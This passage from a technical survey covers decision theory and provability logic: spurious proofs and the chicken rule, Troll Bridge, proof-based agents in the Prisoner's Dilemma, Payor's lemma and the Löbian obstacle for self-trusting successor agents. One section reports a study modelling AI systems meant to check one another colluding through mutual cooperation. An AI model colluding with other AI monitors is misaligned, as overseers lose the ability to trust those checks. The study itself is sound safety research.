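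Slepnev (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem and gives a complete example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. A program Q searches for a proof and hands it to the agent, which checks the proof and acts on it if it is valid. Q looks only for a proof of one sentence, X, which states that taking 5 yields 5 and that doing anything else yields at most 5. If X has a proof, Q finds it, the agent takes 5, and X is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X, and the agent takes 5. According to a comment on *a model of udt with a malicious proof searcher*, Q differs from a normal search only in ignoring the natural proofs.

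*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent built to look for one particular statement isn't maximising anything, since it can only take 5 or run forever. That is a fair description of Q, but an ordinary search can have the same bias by accident. Slepnev considers a world where U does a long computation before it outputs 10. The natural proof has to follow this computation, but the spurious proof doesn't, so it may be much shorter. A search that favours short proofs could then find the spurious one first.

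### Acting against one's own proofs

Nesov's 2011 repair adds a rule before the two steps. For each action a in turn, the agent checks whether PA proves A ≠ a, and if so, takes a immediately. This is known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule.

Suppose PA proved A = 10 → U = 0. It also proves A = 10 → U = 10, so it would prove A ≠ 10. The rule would then make the agent take 10, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA is sound, it doesn't prove A = 10 → U = 0. It proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes 10.

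Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make the theory inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. But a weaker assumption than soundness is enough to rule out such proofs. Suppose the rule checks 10 first and then 5.

- If PA proves A ≠ 10, then by D1 it proves that this proof exists, and so that the rule makes the agent take 10. PA is then inconsistent.
- If PA proves A ≠ 5, the rule makes the agent take 5 unless the first check has already made it take 10. So PA proves that A ≠ 10 has a proof. PA can also carry out the argument in the first case, so it proves that PA is inconsistent. This means that PA+1 is inconsistent.

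The consistency of PA therefore rules out the first case, and the consistency of PA+1 rules out both.

The agent cannot prove that the rule works. It would have to prove that A ≠ 10 and A ≠ 5 have no PA proofs, and if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence has no PA proof. PA cannot even prove that the agent takes 10. If it did, it would also prove A ≠ 5, and the rule would make the agent take 5. PA+2 does prove that the agent takes 10, because it proves the consistency of both PA and PA+1, but the agent searches only for PA proofs.

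### What happens without the rule

Benson-Tilsen worked out what an agent does if it has no such rule and PA can prove the order in which the agent searches. For each action, the agent asks the oracle about a list of possible payoffs in order ("Does PA prove that taking 10 yields 0?") and records the first payoff for which the answer is yes.

For each action, the agent can record only the true payoff or the first one on the list. If PA proves a wrong payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent does not take that action. It then proves every payoff for that action, including the first on the list.

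In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the first payoff listed for taking 10 is 0 and the first listed for taking 5 is 1.

1. If PA proves A ≠ 10, the agent records 0 for taking 10.
2. It records either 1 or 5 for taking 5. Both are larger than 0, so it takes 5.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □(A ≠ 10) → A ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem it proves A ≠ 10, and the agent takes 5.

| First payoff on the list for 5 | First payoff on the list for 10 | The agent takes |
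|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 |

In the second row, the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. PA proves A ≠ 5 by the same Löbian argument, and the agent would still take 10 if taking 5 paid 100.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem predicts the choice for any finite number of actions. It implies that the agent is certain to choose well, whatever the true payoffs, only if the first payoff on every list is at least as large as any possible payoff. Putting ∞ first on every list meets this condition, and is another form of the chicken rule. PA proves that taking 10 yields ∞ only if it proves that the agent does not take 10. If it did prove this, the agent would record ∞ for taking 10, and would take either 10 or another action with ∞ recorded.

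A decision rule from the comments on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* implicitly uses the same mechanism. The rule picks the action with the highest provable lower bound on its payoff. If PA proved that the agent does not take 10, it would also prove every lower bound on the payoff of taking 10, so the agent would take 10.

Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the chicken rule, because an agent that follows it seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The obvious counterpart for an agent that uses probabilities is to take any action whose probability is 0, but in one framework this might only raise the probability to an infinitesimal amount.

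### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) describes a problem that agents with the chicken rule fail. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which here means crossing when PA is inconsistent. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 for staying.

The result is due to Sam Eisenstat, whose original version, *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, has slightly different payoffs and a very simple agent. The agent crosses exactly when PA proves that crossing yields 10. PA is consistent, so the bridge is in fact safe. Yet PA proves that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10. Demski derives this from Löb's theorem. For Eisenstat's agent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a shorter proof, which we can carry out in PA:

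1. Suppose the agent crosses. Then PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10".
2. A proof of that sentence makes the agent cross, and PA can verify this. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, and therefore that the payoff is 10.
3. The payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves Con(PA).
4. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

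The proof does not assume that PA is inconsistent. It derives this from the supposition that the agent crosses, which is false.

Demski objects to the agent having a proof that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be uncertain about what would happen. He does not object to the agent staying where it is, since a proof-based agent cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe.

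The agent's failure is harder to excuse in Demski's second version. This agent assigns probabilities, giving 0 to anything its logic refutes. If it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule.

1. Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
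2. The expected payoff of crossing is −10, which is worse than staying. So the agent can only have crossed because of the rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
4. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent stays even if the explosion would lower its utility by only 0.000001. An agent that assigned a small probability to its logic being inconsistent and weighed that risk would cross.

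Occasional random crossings do not help if the troll counts them as crossing for a bad reason. Demski also states, without giving the proof, that an agent using logical induction (a method of assigning probabilities to unproved sentences) might cross safely for a long time and then stop once it finds the Löbian proof.

### Does adding Con(PA) help?

Adding Con(PA) solves the original bridge problem. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 proves that PA is consistent and that crossing yields 10, so it crosses and gets 10. But if the troll tests the consistency of PA+1 instead, the four-step proof for Eisenstat's agent works again with PA+1 in place of PA. An agent that uses PA+2 can cross that bridge, but not one whose troll tests PA+2. For each theory in this series, some agent with a stronger theory can cross, but no agent can cross when the troll tests the agent's own theory. An axiom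 that asserted the consistency of the whole theory, including the axiom itself, would make the theory inconsistent.

Adding Con(PA) to PA, which gives PA+1, doesn't help with the five-and-ten problem. Löb's theorem holds for PA+1 too, so if PA+1 can prove that the search would find φ first, the agent still takes 5. Weakening the axioms doesn't help either, unless they become too weak for Löb's theorem, which holds even for EA.

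### Axioms or the meaning of "if"

In the discussion below Demski's post, one reader defends the agent by arguing that someone who knows its source code and sees it start to cross should conclude that PA is inconsistent. The agent's proof makes the same inference, so the reader considers its reasoning correct. The agent wants certainty that its logic is consistent, which no such logic can give. On this view the fault lies in the axioms, and the reader imagines the agent asking for "a new theory of logic".

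Another reader instead thinks that this is the right way to reason about the agent from outside but the wrong way for the agent to decide, and that the agent should consider only what its action causes. Demski agrees that this is the problem and compares the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what someone would learn from observing it. The agent treats crossing as evidence that PA is inconsistent and then stays, as though staying could keep PA consistent.

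For the five-and-ten problem, the second view is right. The payoffs don't depend on consistency, and stronger axioms don't change the outcome. The agent goes wrong because not taking 10 is enough to make "A = 10 → U = 0" true.

The axioms and the implication both contribute to the problem on the bridge. Suppose we replaced the agent's choice with "cross" and left everything else unchanged. The payoff would be 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not. PA could no longer prove that the bridge would blow up, but it couldn't prove that crossing is safe either, so a proof-based agent would still have no proof that it should cross. A better reading of "if" would remove the false certainty, and an agent that weighs probabilities could then cross. However, this substitution would fail in Newcomb's problem, because the prediction must change along with the choice.

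Scott Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that a short proof of A = a → U = u shows a genuine connection if any proof of A ≠ a is much longer. Eisenstat devised his example to refute this. PA has no proof that his agent stays, because PA could then also prove that crossing yields 10, and the agent would cross. So the proof that crossing yields −10 isn't the kind of spurious proof the conjecture was meant to detect. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a different measure based on proof length, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

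Demski prefers to let the agent learn what follows from its actions. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would expect to cross safely again, even if it proves "if I cross, the payoff is −10". When a reader objected that this means ignoring conclusive evidence, Demski replied that any solution must do something like this, because an agent whose expectations always follow provable implications will fail at the bridge. Functional decision theory, a successor to updateless decision theory, has the same gap. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which argues for it, acknowledges that a full specification will require a theory of what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output.

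## Which axioms let two agents predict each other and cooperate?

Löb's theorem makes an agent choose badly in the five-and-ten problem. When two agents search for proofs about each other, the same theorem can let both do better than ordinary game theory predicts.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Here is one player's payoff in a typical version:

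| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player one more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So two rational players who play only once both defect and get 0 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Players can have a reason to cooperate if they are programs and each receives the other's source code before choosing. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a simple program, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program, because the other CliqueBot would then defect. But CliqueBot also defects against a copy of itself with one extra space in the code.

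FairBot looks at what the opponent does, not at how its code is written. It cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and FB for FairBot. For every X, PA proves

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

When FairBot plays against itself, each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Substituting FB for X gives FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB), so FB(FB) is equivalent to its own provability, like Henkin's sentence. By Löb's theorem, PA proves FB(FB), so both copies find the proof and cooperate instead of getting stuck in an infinite regress. Levine credits this theorem to Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and four colleagues. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation with a general theory in place of PA.

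### Agents with different axioms

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they reason in different theories. Suppose agent A searches for proofs in a theory S and agent B searches in a theory T, and both theories include EA. Let φ be the sentence "A and B both cooperate". EA can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose EA proves φ.
2. S and T include EA, so they prove φ too.
3. So S proves that B cooperates, and T proves that A cooperates.
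4. Each agent finds the proof it is looking for, so both cooperate.

EA therefore proves that if φ has a proof in EA, then φ holds. Löb's theorem holds for EA, so EA proves φ, and both agents cooperate. The other axioms of S and T make no difference, so one agent could even have Con(PA) as an axiom and the other its negation.

False axioms are still dangerous against other opponents. A FairBot that reasons in a sound theory never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent cooperates. Suppose an opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. This opponent always defects, but a FairBot with the false axiom ¬Con(PA) proves that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets −1.

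### What PA+1 adds

CooperateBot (CB) always cooperates, and DefectBot (DB) always defects. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. Against DefectBot it defects, because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. However, PA cannot prove that FairBot defects here. PA proves that DB(FB) is equivalent to 0 = 1, so it also proves

FB(DB) ↔ □(0 = 1).

"FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to Con(PA). PA+1 proves it, and PA does not.

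This matters if an agent is to defect against CooperateBot, for a payoff of 3, and still cooperate with FairBot. The agent can't tell the two apart only by how they act toward it, because if PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, just as CooperateBot does. It can tell them apart by how they act toward DefectBot, since FairBot defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot cooperates with it.

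PrudentBot (PB), which comes from the same work as the FairBot theorem, uses this test. It cooperates with X if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that Con(PA) implies it, so we can write the whole rule with □:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(Con(PA) → ¬X(DB)).

We can now work out how PrudentBot plays against each of the four programs.

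- CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PA+1 is sound, so it does not prove otherwise, and PrudentBot defects. It gets 3.
- PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot defects against it, and both get 0.
- FairBot passes the DefectBot test, since PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that proof, so PA proves PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB). It also proves FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). If PA proves that both cooperate, then both do, so by Löb's theorem they cooperate.
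- PrudentBot passes its own test. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved 0 = 1, and PA+1 proves that PA does not. So PA proves PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), and by Löb's theorem two PrudentBots cooperate.

The test has to use a stronger theory than the other search. If we change the theories, we get different results:

| Theory for "X cooperates with me" | Theory for "X defects against DefectBot" | Against FairBot | Against itself |
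|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | Both defect | Both defect |
| PA | PA+1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PA+1 | PA+1 | Both cooperate | Both defect |

When both searches use PA, neither FairBot nor the agent passes the test, because PA would have to prove Con(PA). When both use PA+1, FairBot passes, but the agent still fails its own test because it defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot prove.

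PrudentBot's extra search also helps FairBots persist in a population where each search reduces an agent's payoff by a small amount δ. A CooperateBot does better against a FairBot than another FairBot does, because it gets 2 without searching. But if CooperateBots become common, DefectBots can exploit them. PrudentBots keep the number of CooperateBots down by defecting against them. With the payoffs above, CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots all earn 2 − δ if a fraction δ of the population are CooperateBots, δ/3 are PrudentBots and the rest are FairBots. A DefectBot earns only 3δ in this population.

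### Provability logic

Working out each game by hand takes some ingenuity. Provability logic makes it routine. The standard system, GL (for Gödel and Löb), has formulas built from letters such as p and q with the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are the laws of propositional logic and two schemas:

- □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- □(□p → p) → □p

GL's rules are modus ponens and D1, which lets us infer □A once we have proved A. Its axioms, apart from those of ordinary logic, are D2 and the formalised Löb's theorem. D3 isn't included because GL can derive it.

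In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. The forward direction is easy because PA satisfies GL's axioms and rules. For the converse, if GL does not prove a formula, then some finite arrangement of "worlds", of the kind described below, contains a world where the formula is false. Solovay used the diagonal lemma to construct arithmetical sentences that imitate these worlds, and used those sentences to replace the letters so that the result is a sentence PA does not prove.

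A program can decide whether GL proves a given statement, which no program can do for PA. GL is the provability logic of both PA and EA, so PA's extra induction makes no difference to games like these.

### Deciding a game world by world

To find out how two such agents play, we calculate whether each sentence is true in world 0, world 1, world 2 and so on. The connectives work as usual within each world. □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every sentence of the form □φ is true there.

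World 0 represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent. In world 1 PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, in world 2 PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. None of these describes the standard numbers, for which all these theories are consistent, but PA cannot rule any of them out. We can read the results as follows:

- PA proves the sentence if it is true in every world.
- PA+1 proves it if it is true from world 1 on, PA+2 if it is true from world 2 on, and so on.
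- What the agents actually do is the value that the sentence settles on as the numbers increase.

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | True | False | False | False |
| PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot | True | False | False | False |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | True | True | False | False |
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | True | True | True | True |
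| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | True | True | True | True |
| PrudentBot cooperates with PrudentBot | True | True | True | True |

In the third row, the formula for PB(CB) reduces to □(Con(PA) → 0 = 1) because CooperateBot always cooperates. This formula is true in worlds 0 and 1. It is true in world 1 because Con(PA) is false in world 0, so the implication holds in world 0. In world 1, Con(PA) is true and 0 = 1 is false, so the implication fails and the formula is false from world 2 on. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, but proving this requires PA+2.

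The method also works for CupodBot, which cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot's rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. PA proves that if they provably defect, then they defect, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that they defect. When FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects in world 0. In every later world FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so this is how they actually play.

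### Opponents that need stronger theories

Some opponents cooperate only with agents that use a much stronger theory than PA. For each number K, let WaitFairBot be an agent that cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot. PA+K is consistent, so WaitFairBot behaves like a FairBot that reasons in PA+K. But proving that WaitFairBot cooperates requires proving that PA+K is consistent. A FairBot that reasons in PA+(K+1) can prove this, and the two cooperate.

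No agent of this kind can do so for every K if it also defects against DefectBot. By "this kind" we mean agents whose choice depends only on what PA and theories such as PA+1 prove about the opponent's behaviour towards them and towards simpler agents. The world-by-world method gives a short proof:

1. WaitFairBot requires PA+K to be consistent, so it defects against everyone in worlds 0 to K.
2. What an agent does in world K depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot is indistinguishable from DefectBot. So the agent treats them alike in world K.
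3. If K is large enough, the agent's choice against DefectBot has already settled on defection by world K. So it defects against WaitFairBot there too.
4. In every world above K, it is then false that PA+K proves that the agent cooperates. So WaitFairBot defects.

Adding consistency axioms therefore lets an agent cooperate with more opponents, but no fixed number of them is enough for all.

### Agents that stop searching

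The FairBot described so far depends on whether a proof of any length exists, so it is not a program that always halts. FairBotₖ searches only for proofs of at most k symbols, and □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". It might seem that two copies of FairBotₖ should defect, because no proof of at most k symbols could contain an endless chain of proofs about proofs.

Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that they cooperate when k is large enough. In its simplest form, the bounded theorem concerns a formula φ(k) with k as its only free variable. If the theory proves, for all k above some number, that

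□ₖφ(k) → φ(k),

then for every large enough k, φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols. Let φ(k) be "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate". A proof of φ(k) within the limit makes both copies cooperate, so the theory proves the implication, and the conclusion follows.

The proof can be short because it treats all values of k together. Its text is fixed except for the number k, which takes only about log k symbols to write in binary. For large enough k, the proof is therefore far shorter than the search limit, which is k. In Critch's general version, the search limit can be another function of k that grows fast enough compared with log k.

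Critch assumes that the proof system can express every computable function, write numbers compactly and use abbreviations. It must also be able to check its own proofs efficiently, meaning that if φ has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that it does in at most a fixed multiple of n symbols. This last assumption is a version of D1 and D3 that bounds proof length.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a theorem about a specific system, PA with symbols for the two actions. The paper proves that the length of the longer proof is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16, and that this is still enough for bounded Löb's theorem. The Lean proof assistant checked the work. Language models wrote the 159,000 lines of code under the authors' direction, and about 96,000 of those lines went into this result.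 An earlier Lean project by A. M. Berns had covered agents without search limits.

The result gives little indication of how large k has to be in practice. Even without constant factors, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k passes about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be much lower, since this is only what the proof guarantees. Levine lists finding it as an open problem and suggests first tabulating the smallest k that works for two specific agents in a weak system. Running the agents is also difficult, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k.

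### Proving that a search has failed

PA can prove that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot by checking every proof of at most k symbols, so the proof no longer needs Con(PA). But it may be too long for another agent to find.

The shortest proof of what a program does is sometimes longer than k symbols. Let Y be a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that Y defects, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If Y found such a proof, it would cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So the search fails and Y defects. PA can prove that Y defects, but every proof is longer than k symbols.

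The same difficulty affects the bounded PrudentBot that Duclaux and colleagues define, which uses the same system and the same limit k for both searches. To cooperate with FairBotₖ, it has to prove within k symbols that a search of up to k symbols fails. They show that this would give a proof of about n symbols that no contradiction can be proved in n symbols or fewer. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák proved that any proof of this statement needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

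| Opponent | If the short proofs do not exist | If they exist |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot defects and CooperateBot cooperates | The same |
| DefectBot | Both defect | The same |
| FairBotₖ | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Both defect | Both cooperate |

They settled 69 of the 78 pairings of twelve programs, and the other nine depend on questions of this kind. They write that with search limits there is "no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". That is true of their programs, which all use one system, but an agent could still use PA+1 for its DefectBot test. A PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent, so Con(PA) gives a short proof that FairBotₖ's search fails. Con(PA) is therefore still useful to agents with limited time, because it shortens proofs.

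The outcome of FairBotₖ against the bounded CupodBot was an open problem, although the unbounded version can be calculated with only a few worlds. Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBotₖ's code gives CupodBot's code. They chose axioms that treat the two actions alike, so exchanging the actions in a proof gives another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so for every k it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

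They also corrected a published example about a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had written in 2022 that this program cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against every opponent when its proof search limit, k, is large enough. If PA proves that the program defects, PA also proves the implication, because its "if" part is false. The program then finds a proof of the implication and defects, so by the bounded form of Löb's theorem, it does defect.

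### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation. His lemma states that if a theory proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The whole proof takes six lines:

| | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Law of logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1, applied to line 4 |
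| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 |

The proof doesn't use D3 or a sentence from the diagonal lemma. It doesn't need all of D2 either, because line 2 uses only condition M, under which a theory that proves φ → ψ also proves □φ → □ψ.

Payor's lemma assumes more than Löb's theorem does. Löb's theorem starts from □x → x, which the proof of Payor's lemma derives on line 4 from the lemma's assumption. In PA the two assumptions are equivalent, because the formalised Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x.

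*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023) explains the lemma with a group of people. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, everyone does. Critch reads this as "the group is trustworthy". If each member cooperates once they have proved that the group is trustworthy, then □(□x → x) implies x, and by the lemma everyone cooperates. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* states this for three agents and describes the approach as roughly three times as efficient as using Löb's theorem, judged by proof length and complexity.

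A comment on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives another proof, using worlds. Suppose x is false in some world. By the assumption, □(□x → x) is false there too, so that world has access to a second world in which □x is true and x is false. Since x is false in the second world, the same reasoning leads to a third in which x is false. But □x is true in the second world, so x must be true in the third, which is a contradiction. The argument works even if the chain of worlds can go down forever, in which case Löb's theorem fails.

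### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent may have to judge what another program will do before it has a proof. Levine suggests using logical induction for this, since its probabilities improve over time. We can let □x mean "I assign x a probability of at least 0.9" and check which of the arguments still work.

Suppose the agent's theory proves that its probabilities obey the usual laws and that theorems have probability 1.

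- D1 holds, because the theory proves that each of its theorems has probability 1.
- M holds, because if φ implies ψ, then ψ is at least as probable as φ.
- D2 fails. If φ and φ → ψ each have probability 0.9, the probability of ψ may be only 0.8.
- Löb's theorem fails. The theory proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so it proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, but it does not prove 0 = 1.

Payor's lemma needs only D1 and M, so it still holds. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* also notes that the lemma avoids D3 and that Löb's theorem fails in such theories. Its author has since added a caveat but stands by some of the post's core intuitions. It is less clear what happens when an agent's probabilities are only approximately consistent with one another, as a logical inductor's are at any finite time. *Payor's Lemma*, a wiki page last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic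 generalisation only as a possibility.

There is also a cost. Let E be "both agents cooperate", and consider an agent that cooperates if □(□E → E). In PA this amounts to the same thing as FairBot's rule, and *Is there only one FairBot?* observes that several definitions, including Payor's, turn out to be equivalent. But with probabilities, the agent cooperates with DefectBot:

1. The theory proves that DefectBot defects, so it proves that E has probability 0.
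2. It therefore proves ¬□E, and so □E → E.
3. By D1 it proves □(□E → E), so the agent cooperates and gets −1.

This does not happen in PA, because a consistent PA never proves that a sentence has no proof. Feferman's provability predicate leads to the same problem, since it satisfies D1 and D2 but PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable under it. An agent could instead use FairBot's rule and cooperate if the opponent's probability of cooperating is at least 0.9. It would defect against DefectBot, but neither Löb's theorem nor Payor's lemma would guarantee that it cooperates with a copy of itself. So with weaker forms of □, agents that rely on Payor's lemma are still guaranteed to cooperate with each other, but they lose FairBot's protection against defectors.

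Levine also describes programs that need no axioms about provability, because they don't use proofs. They run the opponent's code and base their choice on what it does. With a small probability they act without running it, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

### Agents that see only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues also studied agents that know only roughly which program they face. They worry that AI systems meant to check one another might collude, which in their model means mutual cooperation. Each agent assigns probabilities to the programs it might be facing, and cooperates if those with which it would cooperate have a total probability of at least α. FairBot's protection is weaker here because the actual opponent may not be one of the programs about which the agent has a proof.

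They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that an agent's information removes. They then simulated populations of eight programs, including FairBotₖ and CupodBot, in which successful programs become more common. With α = 0.8 and information about how programs behave, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. With α = 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 is enough. Agents that require certainty cooperate only when they can identify the opponent exactly. These figures assume that the short proofs of failed searches do not exist. If they do exist, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

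## Which axioms would let an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

For two FairBots to cooperate, their theories need to prove only one sentence, that both cooperate. An agent that builds a successor needs much more, because the successor will make choices that its builder has not foreseen but has to accept in advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. The name refers to the way the design repeats, like tiles. The most straightforward way to define such an agent runs into Löb's theorem.

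### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose agent A reasons in a theory T that includes PA, and takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves a goal G. A is considering whether to build agent B, which uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Write □ₜ for provability in T. To approve B, A would have to prove the last line of this table:

| | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If A builds B, then B takes some action b. | B's source code |
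| 2 | If B takes b, then □ₜ(B takes b → G). | B acts only on a proof |
| 3 | □ₜ(B takes b → G) → (B takes b → G) | Reflection for T |
| 4 | If B takes b, then G. | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | If A builds B, then G. | Lines 1 and 4 |

Löb's theorem stops the argument at line 3. For a particular action b, T proves line 3 only if it already proves "B takes b → G". Leaving b as a variable doesn't help. If T proved line 3 for all b at once, it would also prove that if T proves "whatever B does achieves G", then that sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove the sentence itself. So A can approve B only if it can show, without relying on B's proofs, that everything B might do is good. But A would usually build B to find good actions that A could not have found.

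The obstacle remains even when B is no more advanced than A, such as when B is an exact copy of A or is A itself tomorrow. The wiki page *Tiling agents* describes the missing kind of trust as a formal proof that any later agent's conclusions will be true.

### Using another agent's proofs

An assistant that only proves theorems is easier to trust. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) considers a machine that may perform an action once it has established some sentence φ. He describes four cases in which the machine seems entitled to act although it has not proved φ.

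| Kind of trust | What the machine has proved | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic | An assistant has found a proof of φ in T. | φ |
| Reflective | A proof of φ exists, though it may be too long to write out. | φ |
| Reflectively coherent | For every n, T proves φ(n). | ∀n φ(n) |
| Disjunctive | φ ∨ □ₜφ | φ |

The designer can fix the naturalistic and reflective cases by programming the machine to act on □ₜφ whenever it would act on φ. This does not fix the other two cases. For instance, the machine may be unable to derive either φ or □ₜφ from φ ∨ □ₜφ. No consistent theory of this kind can always derive ∀n φ(n) from "T proves φ(n) for every n", because it could then prove its own consistency, by the argument Heck used against selector proofs.

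Delegating decisions is harder than any of these cases, because A has to accept all of B's future judgements, not just one theorem.

### Successor agents with weaker theories

Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove reflection for a weaker one. Let R₀ be PA, and let Rₙ₊₁ be Rₙ plus a reflection axiom for Rₙ for each formula. If A reasons in R₅ and B in R₄, A can prove line 3 and approve B. B can then build an agent that uses R₃, and so on down to PA.

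For some goals, consistency axioms are enough. PA+n proves that PA+(n−1) is consistent, and therefore that every Π1 sentence provable in PA+(n−1) is true. So an agent that uses PA+n can approve one that uses PA+(n−1) if the goal is Π1, such as "the reactor never overheats".

These sequences lose strength at every step. At the bottom, an agent that reasons in PA can still build one that uses a finite part of PA, by Mostowski's theorem, but that successor is weaker still. A better starting point is the theory that combines R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. It proves reflection for each Rₙ, so an agent that uses it can choose n, as large as it likes, when it builds its successor. We can continue the series through larger ordinals, but every chain of successors still ends, because no sequence of ordinals decreases forever.

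A machine could still design a machine more capable than itself. B's theory proves fewer theorems than A's, but B may find proofs a thousand times faster and know far more about the world. The difficulty is that the last agent in the chain cannot approve any successor.

### Theories that descend forever

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered an endless "waterfall" of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each Tₙ consists of PA and reflection for Tₙ₊₁. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each theory is defined in terms of the next.

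However, all the theories in this simple version are inconsistent. Let D be the sentence "at least one of these theories is consistent".

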